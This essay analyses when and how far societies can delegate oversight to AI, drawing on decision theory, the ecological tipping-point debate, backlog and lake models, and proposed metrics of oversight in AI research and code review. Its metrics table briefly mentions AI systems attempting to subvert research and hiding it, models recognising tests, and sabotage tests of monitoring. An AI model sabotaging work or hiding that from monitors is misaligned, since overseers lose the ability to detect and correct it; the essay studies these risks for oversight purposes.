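Risk thresholds limit harm, but people delegate because they expect a benefit. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, consider both in asking when a person should hand a decision to an AI system whose aims may differ from the person's own. The answer depends on how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its aims match the person's, and its *reach*, meaning the options and problems it can access.

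In one of their examples, Alice can open a box and lose 5, gain 3 or gain 8, with equal probability. If she opens it every time, she gains 2 on average. Bob can look into another box and rule out one of the three amounts, so he knows more than she does. But his aims differ from hers. He values an opened box either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability.

If Alice lets Bob decide, she gains about 1.92 on average, so she should keep the decision, though the gap is narrower than the paper's scores suggest. If Bob wanted exactly what she wants, his extra knowledge would raise her average gain to about 2.33, and she should let him decide.

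Herrmann and colleagues argue that delegating one kind of decision to a system can be sensible even when its aims differ from the person's, just as people use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. Delegating every kind of decision, however, requires nearly perfect agreement. A person who learned everything about the system's beliefs and aims would have to end up sharing its preferences among the available actions.

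The theory allows the person to be uncertain about the system's aims, but it requires probabilities for the state of the world, for the system's beliefs and aims, and for the problems that the person and the system would each face. Alice has all of these because the example supplies them. A government considering handing its tax assessments to AI has only rough guesses about most of them, especially the new problems that would arise afterwards. It could learn by trying small tasks first, but Herrmann and colleagues point out that trial and error helps less as the stakes rise.

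In the basic model, delegating also leaves Alice's own ability unchanged, so she can let Bob choose today and open boxes just as well tomorrow. The model therefore omits the loss of skill that makes delegation hard to reverse. Herrmann and colleagues leave sequences of decisions to later research. A ministry that judged each delegation separately might also end up delegating almost everything without checking whether it met the much stricter conditions for doing so.

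### Where the estimates run out

To put a probability on a slow loss, analysts have to define it as an event with a date. They could say the loss has occurred if a parliament orders officials to take tax assessment back from AI and they still can't do it two years later. This definition is precise, but nobody learns the result until a parliament tries, and a country that barely passes the test counts the same as one that passes easily. Sienicki and Sienicki add that failing to recover by a deadline does not prove that the loss is permanent.

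The lack of a track record is harder to fix. Airlines fly so many hours that regulators can check many of their estimates against experience. To be 95% confident that the yearly hazard of losing oversight is below 0.26%, analysts would need almost 1,200 country-years without a loss. If 195 countries all delegated at the same level, that would take six years. But the calculation assumes that countries lose oversight independently, and many would be using the same few AI models. Six years without a loss might then be closer to six observations than to 1,200. This evidence would be even weaker if the loss took longer than six years to appear.

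The example also assumes that the hazard depends only on how much a society delegates now. Two countries might both delegate 42% of their oversight. The first reached that level last year, and its former assessors could return if the software failed. The second has been there for 20 years, and most of its former assessors have retired. If the hazard starts at 0.26% and rises by 10% each year as skills disappear, the risk over 20 years is about 14% rather than 5%. The first country could therefore stay at 42% and still exceed its tolerance.

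Analysts can add this effect to the model if they know how quickly skills disappear. They would then have to track those skills as well as the share of oversight handed to AI, much as Earth-system scientists track both the state of the planet and the pressures on it.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Regulators often postpone a decision until they have enough evidence. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that this can be a mistake with AI, because good evidence may arrive only after action has become less effective. They compare acting early on AI to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone fully understands the disease.

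They recommend acting on incomplete information when a harm could spread quickly through connected systems. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard after interim results from tests in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, without waiting for the final report or for a study that establishes the exact probability of harm.

The argument depends on damage growing faster than the cost of preventing it. If the damage from a fault doubles every month, waiting six months makes it 64 times as large, while six months of extra safeguards cost only about six times as much as one month. Critics of precaution object that it gives up the benefits of new technology. Kolt and colleagues reply on cost-benefit grounds that acting early is better than waiting when damage multiplies and the cost of preventing it only adds up. A regulator can often judge whether a harm would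 spread in this way without knowing how likely it is to start.

The view that probabilities of harm should set the limit applies well to sudden failures, such as a bad update to a system that every benefits office uses. It applies less well to a slow loss of skill, where another year's delay may do only a little more damage than the last. In that case, the reason to act early is that the damage may be irreversible.

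Kolt and colleagues also suggest that human checking may be ineffective at the scale of modern AI, so automated checking may become necessary despite its risks. A government that followed this advice might prevent a rapid failure by handing more of its oversight to automated systems, and it would need to count that as a drawback of the safeguard.

They leave the practical design of such thresholds to later research. A regulator could decide in advance which early signs will trigger action, although this suggestion goes beyond their paper. For example, it might halt further delegation in benefits offices if staff stopped fewer than 70% of planted faults in two tests in a row. The 70% figure would be a judgement, but the regulator could apply it without knowing the yearly hazard.

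## Is there a threshold to find?

How cautious a limit on delegation should be depends on how oversight declines as delegation grows. If the decline is steady, a regulator that sets the limit slightly too high can lower it the next year and recover most of the small loss. But if oversight holds up for years and then collapses, the loss from the same mistake could be permanent. Ecologists have argued for more than a decade about whether natural systems decline steadily or collapse suddenly, and they have far more data than anyone has on oversight.

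### The dispute among ecologists

Most ecologists accept that some ecosystems can change abruptly, as when a clear lake turns murky. They disagree about how common such changes are and whether the living world as a whole could change this way.

Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018), in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, argued that global thresholds are far from certain and that life on land, considered by itself, has none. One reason to doubt a global threshold is that a forest in Brazil and a grassland in Mongolia face different pressures, and the collapse of one hardly affects the other. If thousands of regions each change abruptly but at different times, the global total declines smoothly. It would fall abruptly only if the regions reached their thresholds together or if collapse in some regions caused collapse in others.

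Montoya and colleagues also gave the example of the Polynesians who reached Hawaii about 1,500 years ago and wiped out so many species that even the worldwide extinction rate would have been exceptional in those decades. The critics saw no reason why that should have caused a collapse beyond the islands.

In *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge*, Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020) looked for thresholds in 36 sets of results from meta-analyses, which pool the findings of many earlier studies. The sets held 4,601 field measurements of how ecosystems responded to pressures such as warming, fertiliser, fishing and species loss. The group ordered the measurements from weak pressure to strong to see whether the responses jumped.

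In 23 of the 36 sets, the response changed with the pressure. A threshold should also make the results spread out. Ecosystems tolerate different amounts of pressure, so at a given pressure some will have crossed their thresholds and others won't. The spread changed significantly in eight sets, but only three of those changes fitted a threshold: the effects of land use on mammals, of warming on corals, and of fertiliser on the respiration of microbes. If ecosystems had two alternative states, the responses should also have formed two separate clusters, but they didn't in any of the 36 sets.

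The study by Hillebrand and colleagues is strong evidence that researchers can rarely locate thresholds in pooled data, but weaker evidence that thresholds are rare. When the team ran its tests on artificial data with built-in thresholds, moderate random variation was enough to hide the thresholds. Few of the real experiments lasted more than some tens of generations of the organisms involved. Two members of the team, Donohue and Montoya, had also written the 2018 critique, so the study was not an independent check on it.

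Other evidence suggests that thresholds do exist. *Special feature*, which collects studies of long ecological records such as lake sediments, reports several cases in which ecosystems reorganised in response to outside pressure, and recommends using such records to detect these changes. *Disturbance theory for ecosystem ecologists* describes threshold responses as common but hard to predict. Some ecosystems change little under heavy damage and respond sharply only when it gets worse, so a forest that loses half its trees to insects may not lose half its growth. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* attributes the dispute partly to scale and method, since some researchers study a single reef or savannah and others look for patterns across the planet. Both sides could be right if abrupt changes in single places add up to a smooth decline overall.

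Hillebrand warned in idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020) that people who wait for a clear tipping point may overlook small changes that add up, and may come to see a damaged ecosystem as healthy.

### What authority a boundary has without a threshold

In their 2018 reply to the critics, Rockström and colleagues wrote that a planetary boundary is "not equivalent to a global threshold or tipping point". They compared the tipping point to a cliff and the boundary to a fence near it. The Stockholm Resilience Centre had already accused the critics, in *A fundamental misrepresentation of the planetary boundaries framework* (2017), of repeating an error that the Breakthrough Institute made in 2012. In *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary*, Montoya, Donohue and Pimm welcomed the 2018 statement but did not find the comparison to a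 fence helpful, and complained that the new measures of biosphere integrity lacked units. Rockström, Richardson and Steffen replied in *A doubly frustrating exchange* (2018) that their papers define all the terms carefully.

Rockström and colleagues are right that a boundary, as they define it, doesn't require a threshold. Their 2009 proposal included a boundary for land even though it found no global threshold there. But a threshold changes the reason for having a boundary. Where there is good evidence of a threshold, as with the polar ice sheets, going slightly past it could cause a large loss. Where losses grow gradually, the boundary marks a level of loss that scientists consider unacceptable. Eleven extinctions per million species a year, just over the boundary of ten, are then worse than nine in the same way that nine are worse than seven. Governments can still use the number to coordinate,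 but a government that accepts a little more loss isn't making a factual mistake.

Many readers assume that crossing a planetary boundary sets off abrupt ecological change. *Thresholds of biodiversity and ecosystem function in a forest ecosystem undergoing dieback* states that planetary boundaries depend on the existence of ecological thresholds. This makes a crossed boundary hard to interpret when nothing dramatic follows. *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* notes that much of the world's land appears to have passed the cautious limit for the abundance of wild species, yet most ecosystems still function. Either the damage is delayed or the limit was too strict, and the crossing alone is not enough to tell which.

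### The licence objection

Montoya and colleagues also argue that a boundary creates a moral hazard, because it implies that growth within the limit is acceptable. If the planet is not visibly collapsing, people may conclude that they can go on depleting it.

The objection that a boundary encourages people to go right up to it is stronger where there is no threshold. If the danger begins at a threshold, reducing oversight as far as a boundary set short of it does little harm. Without a threshold, every reduction does some harm, and calling everything within the boundary "safe" hides this. Suppose a ministry leaves 5% of its automated decisions without human review and then learns that the national boundary is 20%. Its finance director may see the other 15 percentage points as savings the ministry has failed to make.

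Montoya and colleagues don't show that governments have used up an allowance in this way. In their main practical example, a limit on one variable instead led people to damage another. Advisers who feared a tipping point in the supply of timber from European forests recommended planting hardier species and thinning the trees, which endangered old forests and the species that depend on them. Pimm, Davies and Gittleman have since renewed the criticism, calling the ever-changing boundaries for biodiversity misleading and harmful to conservation on the ground.

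The critics praise international targets to protect 17% of the world's land and 10% of its oceans. These numbers are also chosen, and a government could read them as permission to exploit the remaining 83% and 90%. The licence objection therefore counts more against the word "safe" than against drawing a line. A country could partly answer this objection by requiring offices to justify any loss of oversight, even one that leaves them well within the boundary.

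### How a backlog can grow without limit

Nobody has shown that oversight has a sharp threshold, but simple models can show how one might arise. The numbers in the models below are illustrative and do not describe any real institution.

An office uses AI to make decisions that people must review. New decisions arrive at a rate of d a day, and U decisions are waiting. The reviewers clear this many a day:

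C × U / (K + U)

C is the most decisions the reviewers could clear in a day, and K is the backlog at which they clear half that many. They clear more per day when the backlog is longer because, when few decisions are waiting, some reviewers have no case in their specialty. If d new decisions arrive each day, the backlog U stops growing when the reviewers clear decisions as fast as they arrive, at U = K × d / (C − d).

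With C = 100 and K = 50, the office gets these results:

| New decisions a day | Backlog | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1 day |
| 80 | 200 | 2.5 days |
| 95 | 950 | 10 days |
| 100 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Raising the load from 50 to 80 adds 150 decisions to the backlog, while raising it from 80 to 95, half as large a step, adds 750. The backlog grows faster because the reviewers are close to the most they can do, not because anything in the office has broken.

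In *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System*, Gazeau (2026) uses the same formula for how fast nature and technology process waste. His hard threshold is the point where waste exceeds the maximum processing rate. At a lower, soft threshold, accumulated waste stops the growth of the activity that produces it. If the office stopped taking on more work once 200 decisions were waiting, its soft threshold would be 80 new decisions a day and its hard threshold 100.

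In Gazeau's model, activity settles at the soft threshold by itself as long as it responds to the waste immediately. It can stay above the hard threshold only if the response is delayed or missing. In delegation to AI, the timing of review affects how soon the response comes. If a planning office must have someone review each permit before issuing it, builders will soon complain about the wait, and the office will have to hire reviewers or take on less work. If the AI system's decisions take effect at once and people review them later, builders don't have to wait, so they don't complain. The load can then rise past 100 while thousands of unchecked decisions are already in force.

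Managers may also have less time than they expect. Suppose the load jumps from 50 decisions a day to 120, and the manager wants to act before the backlog grows from 50 to 200. The backlog reaches 200 in about three days, because the reviewers are not yet working at full speed. A simple estimate gives seven and a half days, because the load exceeds the maximum by 20 a day and the backlog has to grow by 150. In Gazeau's similar example for waste, the simple estimate is more than three times too long.

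A pure backlog is slow to clear, but clearing it doesn't require cutting the load any further than preventing it would have. If the backlog has reached 2,000 and the load falls to 80 a day, the office needs about 130 days to bring it down to 250.

### Why a murky lake stays murky

Ecologists use a simple model of a shallow lake to show how a loss can become hard to reverse. Phosphorus from farmland feeds algae, which cloud the water. When the algae die and decay, they use up oxygen, and mud without oxygen releases phosphorus that it had stored. One version of the model is:

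dx/dt = a − x + x⁸ / (1 + x⁸)

Here x is the phosphorus in the water, dx/dt is how fast it changes, and a is the amount that washes in from farms, all in scaled units. The lake loses phosphorus at the rate x. The last term is the phosphorus released from the mud, which is close to zero in a clean lake and rises steeply towards 1 as x passes 1.

The lake is steady when the inflow a equals x − x⁸ / (1 + x⁸). As x rises from zero, this expression climbs to 0.660 at x = 0.77, falls to 0.389 at x = 1.20, and then climbs again. A clear lake therefore stays clear as the inflow rises slowly to 0.66. Just above that, no clear steady state exists, and x jumps from 0.77 to about 1.64. When the farmers reduce the inflow, the lake stays murky until the inflow falls below 0.39, at which point x drops from 1.20 to about 0.39.

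This dependence on the past is called *hysteresis*, and it makes a change harder to reverse than to prevent. At an inflow of 0.67, the farmers could have kept the lake clear with a cut of slightly more than 0.01. Once the lake has turned murky, they need a cut of 0.28, about 28 times as large, because it must also offset the phosphorus coming out of the mud.

At any inflow between 0.39 and 0.66, the lake can be either clear or murky. At an inflow of 0.5, a clear lake has an x of about 0.5 and a murky one about 1.45, with the dividing line at 1. A storm that raised x by 0.5 at once could turn a clear lake murky. At an inflow of 0.6, a storm a little over half that size would be enough, although the lake would look almost as clear as before. *Setting up the physical principles of resilience* (Bertolami and Nyström, 2026) describes how, in both societies and nature, gradual change wears down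 a system's resilience until a small shock can push it into another state. The paper adds that resilience is neither good nor bad in itself, since it can also preserve a state that people want to leave.

### Which model fits delegation

For delegation, the inflow would be outside pressure to hand over work, such as falling AI prices or competition from other firms. The mud would be anything left by earlier delegation that leads to more of it, such as lost staff, forms rewritten for the software, or savings already promised to the finance ministry. A tax authority might therefore keep the software even if it became worse or more expensive.

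The backlog model fits the daily work of review better, because a backlog can grow without a vicious circle whenever there are more decisions than people can read. But it can become hard to reverse if it also wears down the reviewers. Suppose every 20 waiting decisions reduce the office's full capacity by one review a day, because tired reviewers resign or spend their time answering complaints. The most the office can clear then falls from 100 a day to about 73. With 70 new decisions a day, the backlog settles at about 159. But if one bad month pushes it above 441, it keeps growing even after the load has returned to 70. By the time 1,000 decisions are waiting, the reviewers can clear only about 48 a day, so the load has to fall below that before the backlog starts to shrink.

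Gazeau describes the same process in nature, where antibiotic residues can harm the microbes that break down waste.

Nobody appears to have fitted either model to data on delegation, so choosing between them is a matter of inference. The backlog model is probably the better guide to offices that still have their reviewers, while the lake model describes what could follow once those reviewers have gone. Some delegation fits neither model. For example, a library that lets software recommend books can return the job to its librarians at any time.

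### Whether the feedbacks are strong enough

According to the gradual disempowerment argument, people's losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. This could produce a tipping point, but reinforcement alone is not enough. If the power of 8 in the lake model is replaced with 2, the mud still releases more phosphorus as the lake gets dirtier. But each extra unit in the water draws at most 0.65 of a unit out of the mud, while adding a whole unit to the lake's losses. The lake gets steadily murkier as the inflow rises, without any jump, and recovers along the same path when the inflow falls. With the power of 8, an extra unit can draw out as much as two units, which is more than it adds to the losses.

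The same test applies to delegation. Suppose that, for every 100 tasks organisations hand to AI, competition and lobbying lead others to hand over 65 more. Those 65 lead to about 42 more, and so on, until the total approaches 286. The feedback nearly triples the original change but does not run away, as it would if every 100 tasks led to more than 100 others. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect the number to be above zero, but they do not show that it exceeds 100.

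People may also take tasks back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include only feedbacks that make matters worse. He argues that society in their scenarios slides towards disaster without serious opposition, which would be unusual in history. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. The Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers at risk from AI are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise than earlier groups.

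In the example, suppose competition leads to 120 new handovers for every 100, so the total would grow without limit. If resistance reverses 30 of those 120, every 100 handovers lead to a net 90 more, and the total levels off at 1,000. Resistance has prevented unlimited growth, but delegation has still increased tenfold.

Jedlička's examples do not prove that resistance works. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it attacks. He also accepts that disempowerment could proceed for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He offers mechanisms that future scenarios should include, but does not estimate their strength.

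The disagreement depends on whether resistance weakens as delegation grows. A strike hurts an employer that needs its workers, so strikes lose force as AI replaces workers. Suppose resistance reverses 30 of every 120 handovers today but only 10 of every 120 twenty years from now. The net figure then rises from 90 to 110, and a process that would have stopped keeps growing. That would be a real threshold, and resistance that seemed to work early on would be poor evidence against it. But votes and courts depend less directly on people's labour, so a country where strikes no longer work could still have a parliament that can forbid a use of AI.

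Some writers on existential risk use the term *disempowerment spiral* for a process in which a threat weakens people's ability to respond to it. For example, if a criminal gang bribes the local police, the city may pass the point of no return long before the gang controls everything. One objection is that institutions respond once they suffer serious damage, as the American government did over airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This objection is strong for a visible attack but weaker for a slow loss of oversight, which may offer no such moment and may even feel like a gain, because a person with an AI assistant can do more than before. Institutions may also overestimate how much capacity they have left, just as a bank can look sound until its customers all ask for their money.

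Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI and protect workers differently. That weakens the case for a global threshold, just as separate forests and grasslands do in ecology. But countries are more closely linked than ecosystems on different continents. Many use the same few AI models, and a state that delegates less may fear falling behind its rivals. A threshold that several countries cross together therefore seems most plausible where these links are strongest, such as in finance or military planning.

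There may also be a threshold in how the public reacts to AI. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. Protest can spread suddenly, often surprising even those involved. Delegation to AI might therefore rise smoothly for years and end in an abrupt backlash.

### Data that would settle the question

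Anderies, Barfuss and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptualizing World-Earth System resilience*, point out that scientists cannot test a global threshold by crossing it and watching whether the planet recovers, because they have only one Earth. Researchers who study oversight have more cases to observe, because countries have thousands of tax offices, hospitals and banks, and some of these will delegate too much to AI.

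The researchers would have to follow individual offices over time. Suppose 1,000 offices each collapse abruptly, at levels of delegation spread evenly between 40% and 90%. If they all delegate more at the same pace, 20 collapse with each additional percentage point. The national average falls in a straight line, and a researcher who saw only that line would conclude there were no thresholds. The data Hillebrand and colleagues pooled could hide thresholds for the same reason.

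Slow recovery from small disturbances can give some warning that a limit is near. In the lake model, a small disturbance takes about 2.7 times as long to fade at an inflow of 0.65 as at 0.5. An office could measure how long its reviewers take to recover from a busy week. But recovery also slows in the simple backlog model, where a small surge fades about six times more slowly at 80 new decisions a day than at 50. Slow recovery therefore shows that an office is nearing a limit, but not whether it could return after crossing it.

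A better test would compare two groups of offices that both delegate 50% of their decisions, one that has never delegated more and one that has come back down from 80%. If staff in the first group catch 80% of planted faults and staff in the second catch only 60%, the earlier delegation has made staff worse at catching faults. If the gap closes within a year, the second group was slow to recover. If it remains for as long as both groups stay at 50%, that is evidence of hysteresis. Researchers would have to choose at random which offices return to 50%, since offices that choose to cut back may have had weaker staff from the start.

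Trials in single offices would miss feedbacks that work through competition and politics. To study those, researchers could track over several years how often organisations take work back from AI after failures of similar severity. If this became rarer as delegation grew, the forces that limit delegation would be weakening, and researchers might be able to detect that before any collapse.

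## Can society's oversight of AI be measured?

A limit on how much oversight societies hand to AI needs a measurable variable, whether the limit comes from research, a vote or an estimate of risk. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is a good example of such a variable. It rises when people burn more coal and causes the warming they want to avoid, so it tracks both the pressure and the harm. Observatories in many countries measure it every year, and no government can lower the reading by changing a definition.

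A control variable for oversight should respond as societies hand more oversight to AI, track the resulting harm, allow independent people to measure it repeatedly, and resist manipulation. These four tests are inferred from the planetary boundaries, though some planetary variables would fail them. No candidate for oversight passes all four yet.

Oversight is hard to measure partly because there are two harms to track. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from an AI system, such as a missed diagnosis. The gradual disempowerment argument adds a second harm, that people lose the ability to reclaim decisions handed to AI. This could happen even if the system makes very few mistakes, but most existing data concern mistakes.

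### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed plan for measuring oversight. It covers only the research and development (R&D) that companies do to build new AI systems, but its terms would also apply to a tax office or a hospital.

The oversight gap is *oversight demand* (the oversight a process needs) minus *oversight achieved* (the oversight it gets). Chan and colleagues add *oversight capacity*, the ability to provide oversight, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Capacity is separate from oversight achieved because a company may have 20 able reviewers but assign them to other work to save money.

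Automation could narrow the gap. If AI systems write the routine code, researchers have more time to check it, although they may spend that time making AI more capable instead. AI systems leave long records of their work, and a company can watch them continuously, which few employees would accept. AI could also improve the tools for checking, or reduce the need for checks by making fewer errors than people.

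Automating AI research could also widen the gap. Automated researchers can produce more experiments and code than people can read, and some of the results may be too unfamiliar to judge. Researchers who no longer work on the code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot faults, and companies may employ fewer of them. If progress speeds up, each decision may matter more, because the next model could be a much larger step than the last. Chan and colleagues don't predict which effects will be stronger.

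Measures of society's oversight of AI can track changes in demand for oversight rather than its absolute level, because oversight costs money and slows research, and people disagree about how much of either to accept. Suppose a laboratory's staff read 40% of its AI-written code. A regulator who wants people to read all of it sees a gap of 60 percentage points, while a manager who thinks 40% is enough sees none. They could still agree that demand has doubled since last year.

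A society would have to decide how much oversight each kind of work needs before anyone could measure how much is missing. People disagree about how much is needed, which is a problem for any fixed boundary. They also disagree about how much warming to accept, but they can all use the same measurement of carbon dioxide concentration.

Ten of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose relate to oversight. The other four (AI performance on research tasks, computing efficiency, the uses of computing power, and computing power's share of spending) track automation or the pace of AI progress.

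| Metric | What it bears on | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Demand | Results depend on the people and tasks |
| Tests of whether monitoring catches deliberate sabotage | Capacity | Test conditions differ from real work |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Demand | Models may recognise a test |
| Staff surveys on AI use | Capacity | Staff may misjudge the benefit |
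| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Demand, oversight achieved | Staff may understate it |
| Researchers' use of time | Oversight achieved | Time does not show attention |
| Defects in AI output, by level of review | Demand, oversight achieved | Companies define defects differently |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Demand | AI systems may hide them |
| Number and performance of researchers | Capacity, oversight achieved | Numbers change for other reasons |
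| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Demand | Practice may differ from the rules |

The defect metric comes closest to measuring the gap directly. A company would take random samples of AI output and record who reviewed each item, what defects it had, how serious they were and when somebody found them. But the company can count only the defects it finds. If, for example, 1,000 changes contain 50 defects, a team that finds 80% of them reports 40, while a team that finds 40% reports only 20, so the team with worse oversight appears to have the lower defect rate.

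### What AI companies report about delegation

Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's R&D work as of August 2026, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development put the share at under 1% in February. When Claude leads a task, it completes most of it from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May.

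These measures track delegation, which puts pressure on oversight, but they don't show what condition the oversight is in. A company where AI writes 80% of the code and engineers study every line may have better oversight than one where AI writes 20% and nobody looks at it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve an output without understanding it, so the definition of "leads" doesn't guarantee understanding.

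A share also has little room to rise as it nears 100%, even if the amount of AI work keeps growing. If AI writes 80 of a company's 100 changes one year and 900 of 1,000 the next, its share rises by only ten percentage points, while the number of AI-written changes rises more than elevenfold. Anthropic produces these figures itself, using its own models to rate who leads the work.

Other reports suggest that people are struggling to check AI's work. Human review of code has become the constraint on Anthropic's work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They found no leading AI company that publishes a measure of how well its staff understand AI's output. The nearest substitute is how often people intervene when an AI agent is working,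 but someone may intervene because the program crashed, without having read any of the agent's work.

### How review changed when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) includes data on both delegation and review. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the product.

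Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues whose use of AI had not changed, He and colleagues estimated that AI alone multiplied output by about 1.5. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are in the size of the increase.

The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were writing them, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Silent approvals stayed around 50%. The share of pull requests that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

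For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. If the review figures cover the same two periods, people reviewed 89 of the 100 and about 211 of the 310. The number of reviews more than doubled, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Oversight would therefore appear to have improved if measured by the number of reviews, but to have declined if measured by the share of pull requests reviewed.

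Whether the oversight gap widened depends on how much human review the extra changes needed. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The AI reviewers may have worked well enough to make human review unnecessary. But reversals don't capture undiscovered defects or code that will be hard to maintain, so the damage could also come later. The company adopted AI enthusiastically and budgeted generously for it, so its results may not be typical.

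In a sample from 224 organisations' public software projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that people still reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use. The rate was usually lower where AI use was visible, but that difference disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. However, human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of their early-2024 rate for work with visible AI use and to 46% for the rest.

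*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, but notes that people may have looked at them without recording it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. Reviewers may be working harder on the changes they read while leaving more unread, so neither figure is enough to measure oversight on its own.

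### A worked example of the gap

Suppose a team can review 120 changes a day and receives 100 (both numbers are invented). Output then grows to 2.09 times its earlier level, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied, so 209 changes arrive each day. The team can now review only 57% of them, and the other 89 either join a backlog or take effect unchecked.

The gap provides no early warning because it is zero at 100 changes a day and still zero at 120, when the team has no slack left. The ratio of capacity to demand is more useful because it falls with the first extra change. It drops from 120% to 100% and then to 57%. A manager could set a boundary at 110% and act before any change goes unread.

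Both measures depend on what counts as a review and which changes need one. If the reviewers approve half of their 120 changes without thinking, they carefully review only 60 of the 209 changes, or 29%. If only half of the 209 changes need a person's attention, and the team can tell which ones, it can review all of those roughly 105 changes.

### Calculating how much people must review

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, offers a way to put a number on demand. Suppose an AI system gets a share σ of its outputs right, and reviewers catch and correct a share c of the errors in what they read. If they read a share r of all outputs, the share of final results that are right is:

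σ + (1 − σ) × c × r

If the required share is p, reviewers must read at least:

r = (p − σ) / ((1 − σ) × c)

In Azevedo's example, the AI gets 55% right, reviewers catch 65% of the errors in what they read, and 80% of the final results must be right, so reviewers have to read about 85% of the output. The team, which can do 120 reviews a day, could delegate about 140 outputs a day to the AI. With 209 outputs, it would need 179 reviews, and if it did only 120, about 72% of the results would be right.

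Better AI reduces the amount of review needed, and a loss of skill among reviewers increases it. If the system got 70% right, reviewers would need to read only 51% of its output, so 120 reviews would be enough for about 234 outputs. In the original example, if reviewers caught less than about 56% of errors, the team could not reach 80% accuracy even by reading everything.

People still have to choose the required quality, but two groups that choose differently can use the same measurements and see exactly where they differ. However, the formula counts all errors equally, so a misspelt name counts as much as a wrongful eviction. Azevedo tested the wider theory on simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow, not in a working institution.

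Azevedo also describes *masking*, in which corrections hide the AI's weakness. If a system gets 67% right and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, the final results are 90% right. A manager who sees only the 90% may lay off the reviewers, and quality then falls to 67%. Masking also delays warnings, because when the AI's own success rate drops by ten percentage points, the final results drop by only three. A measure of final quality therefore tracks harm to customers but changes little as pressure on reviewers grows, so someone also needs to test the AI's work before it is corrected.

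The theory's rule for spreading work across tasks is less convincing. It delegates the most work on tasks where the AI is right about 75% of the time, and less than a third as much where the AI is right 99% of the time, because review rarely finds errors in those tasks. That is a poor reason to withhold work from a reliable system, though it does justify assigning reviewers to other tasks.

### Testing whether people understand

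Bodkin and colleagues object that Chan and colleagues' metrics don't show what level would signal too much risk. They propose *comprehension audits*, in which independent experts choose a piece of AI research and question the people responsible for it, at short notice and without letting AI answer for them. If nobody on the team could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it until someone could.

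Auditors could check a random sample of the work. If teams would fail on 25% of it, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. That is enough to raise an alarm but not to measure a control variable precisely. If four of the 17 fail, the true rate could be from about 10% to 47%. With 25 failures in 100 audits, the range narrows to about 17–34%, but this takes nearly six times as many audits.

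This approach measures understanding more directly than a count of reviews and is harder to cheat, although staff might cram before the meeting. But no AI company has tried it, the grading rules are untested, and auditors may hesitate to fail a company they depend on for money or access.

Planted faults, as in the earlier benefits office example, would avoid the weakness of defect counts. The testers know how many faults exist, so a careless team can't improve its score by finding fewer. The sabotage tests that Chan and colleagues propose are similar but mostly test monitoring systems. A test of society's oversight would also have to measure what people can still do when those systems fail.

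### Conversations that may weaken people's judgement

Oversight also depends on people forming their own views, and a company's review records show little about whether they do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of problems with this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers came from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, and included Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

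They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the danger in the rest from "none" to "severe". In a check, more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of human ratings.

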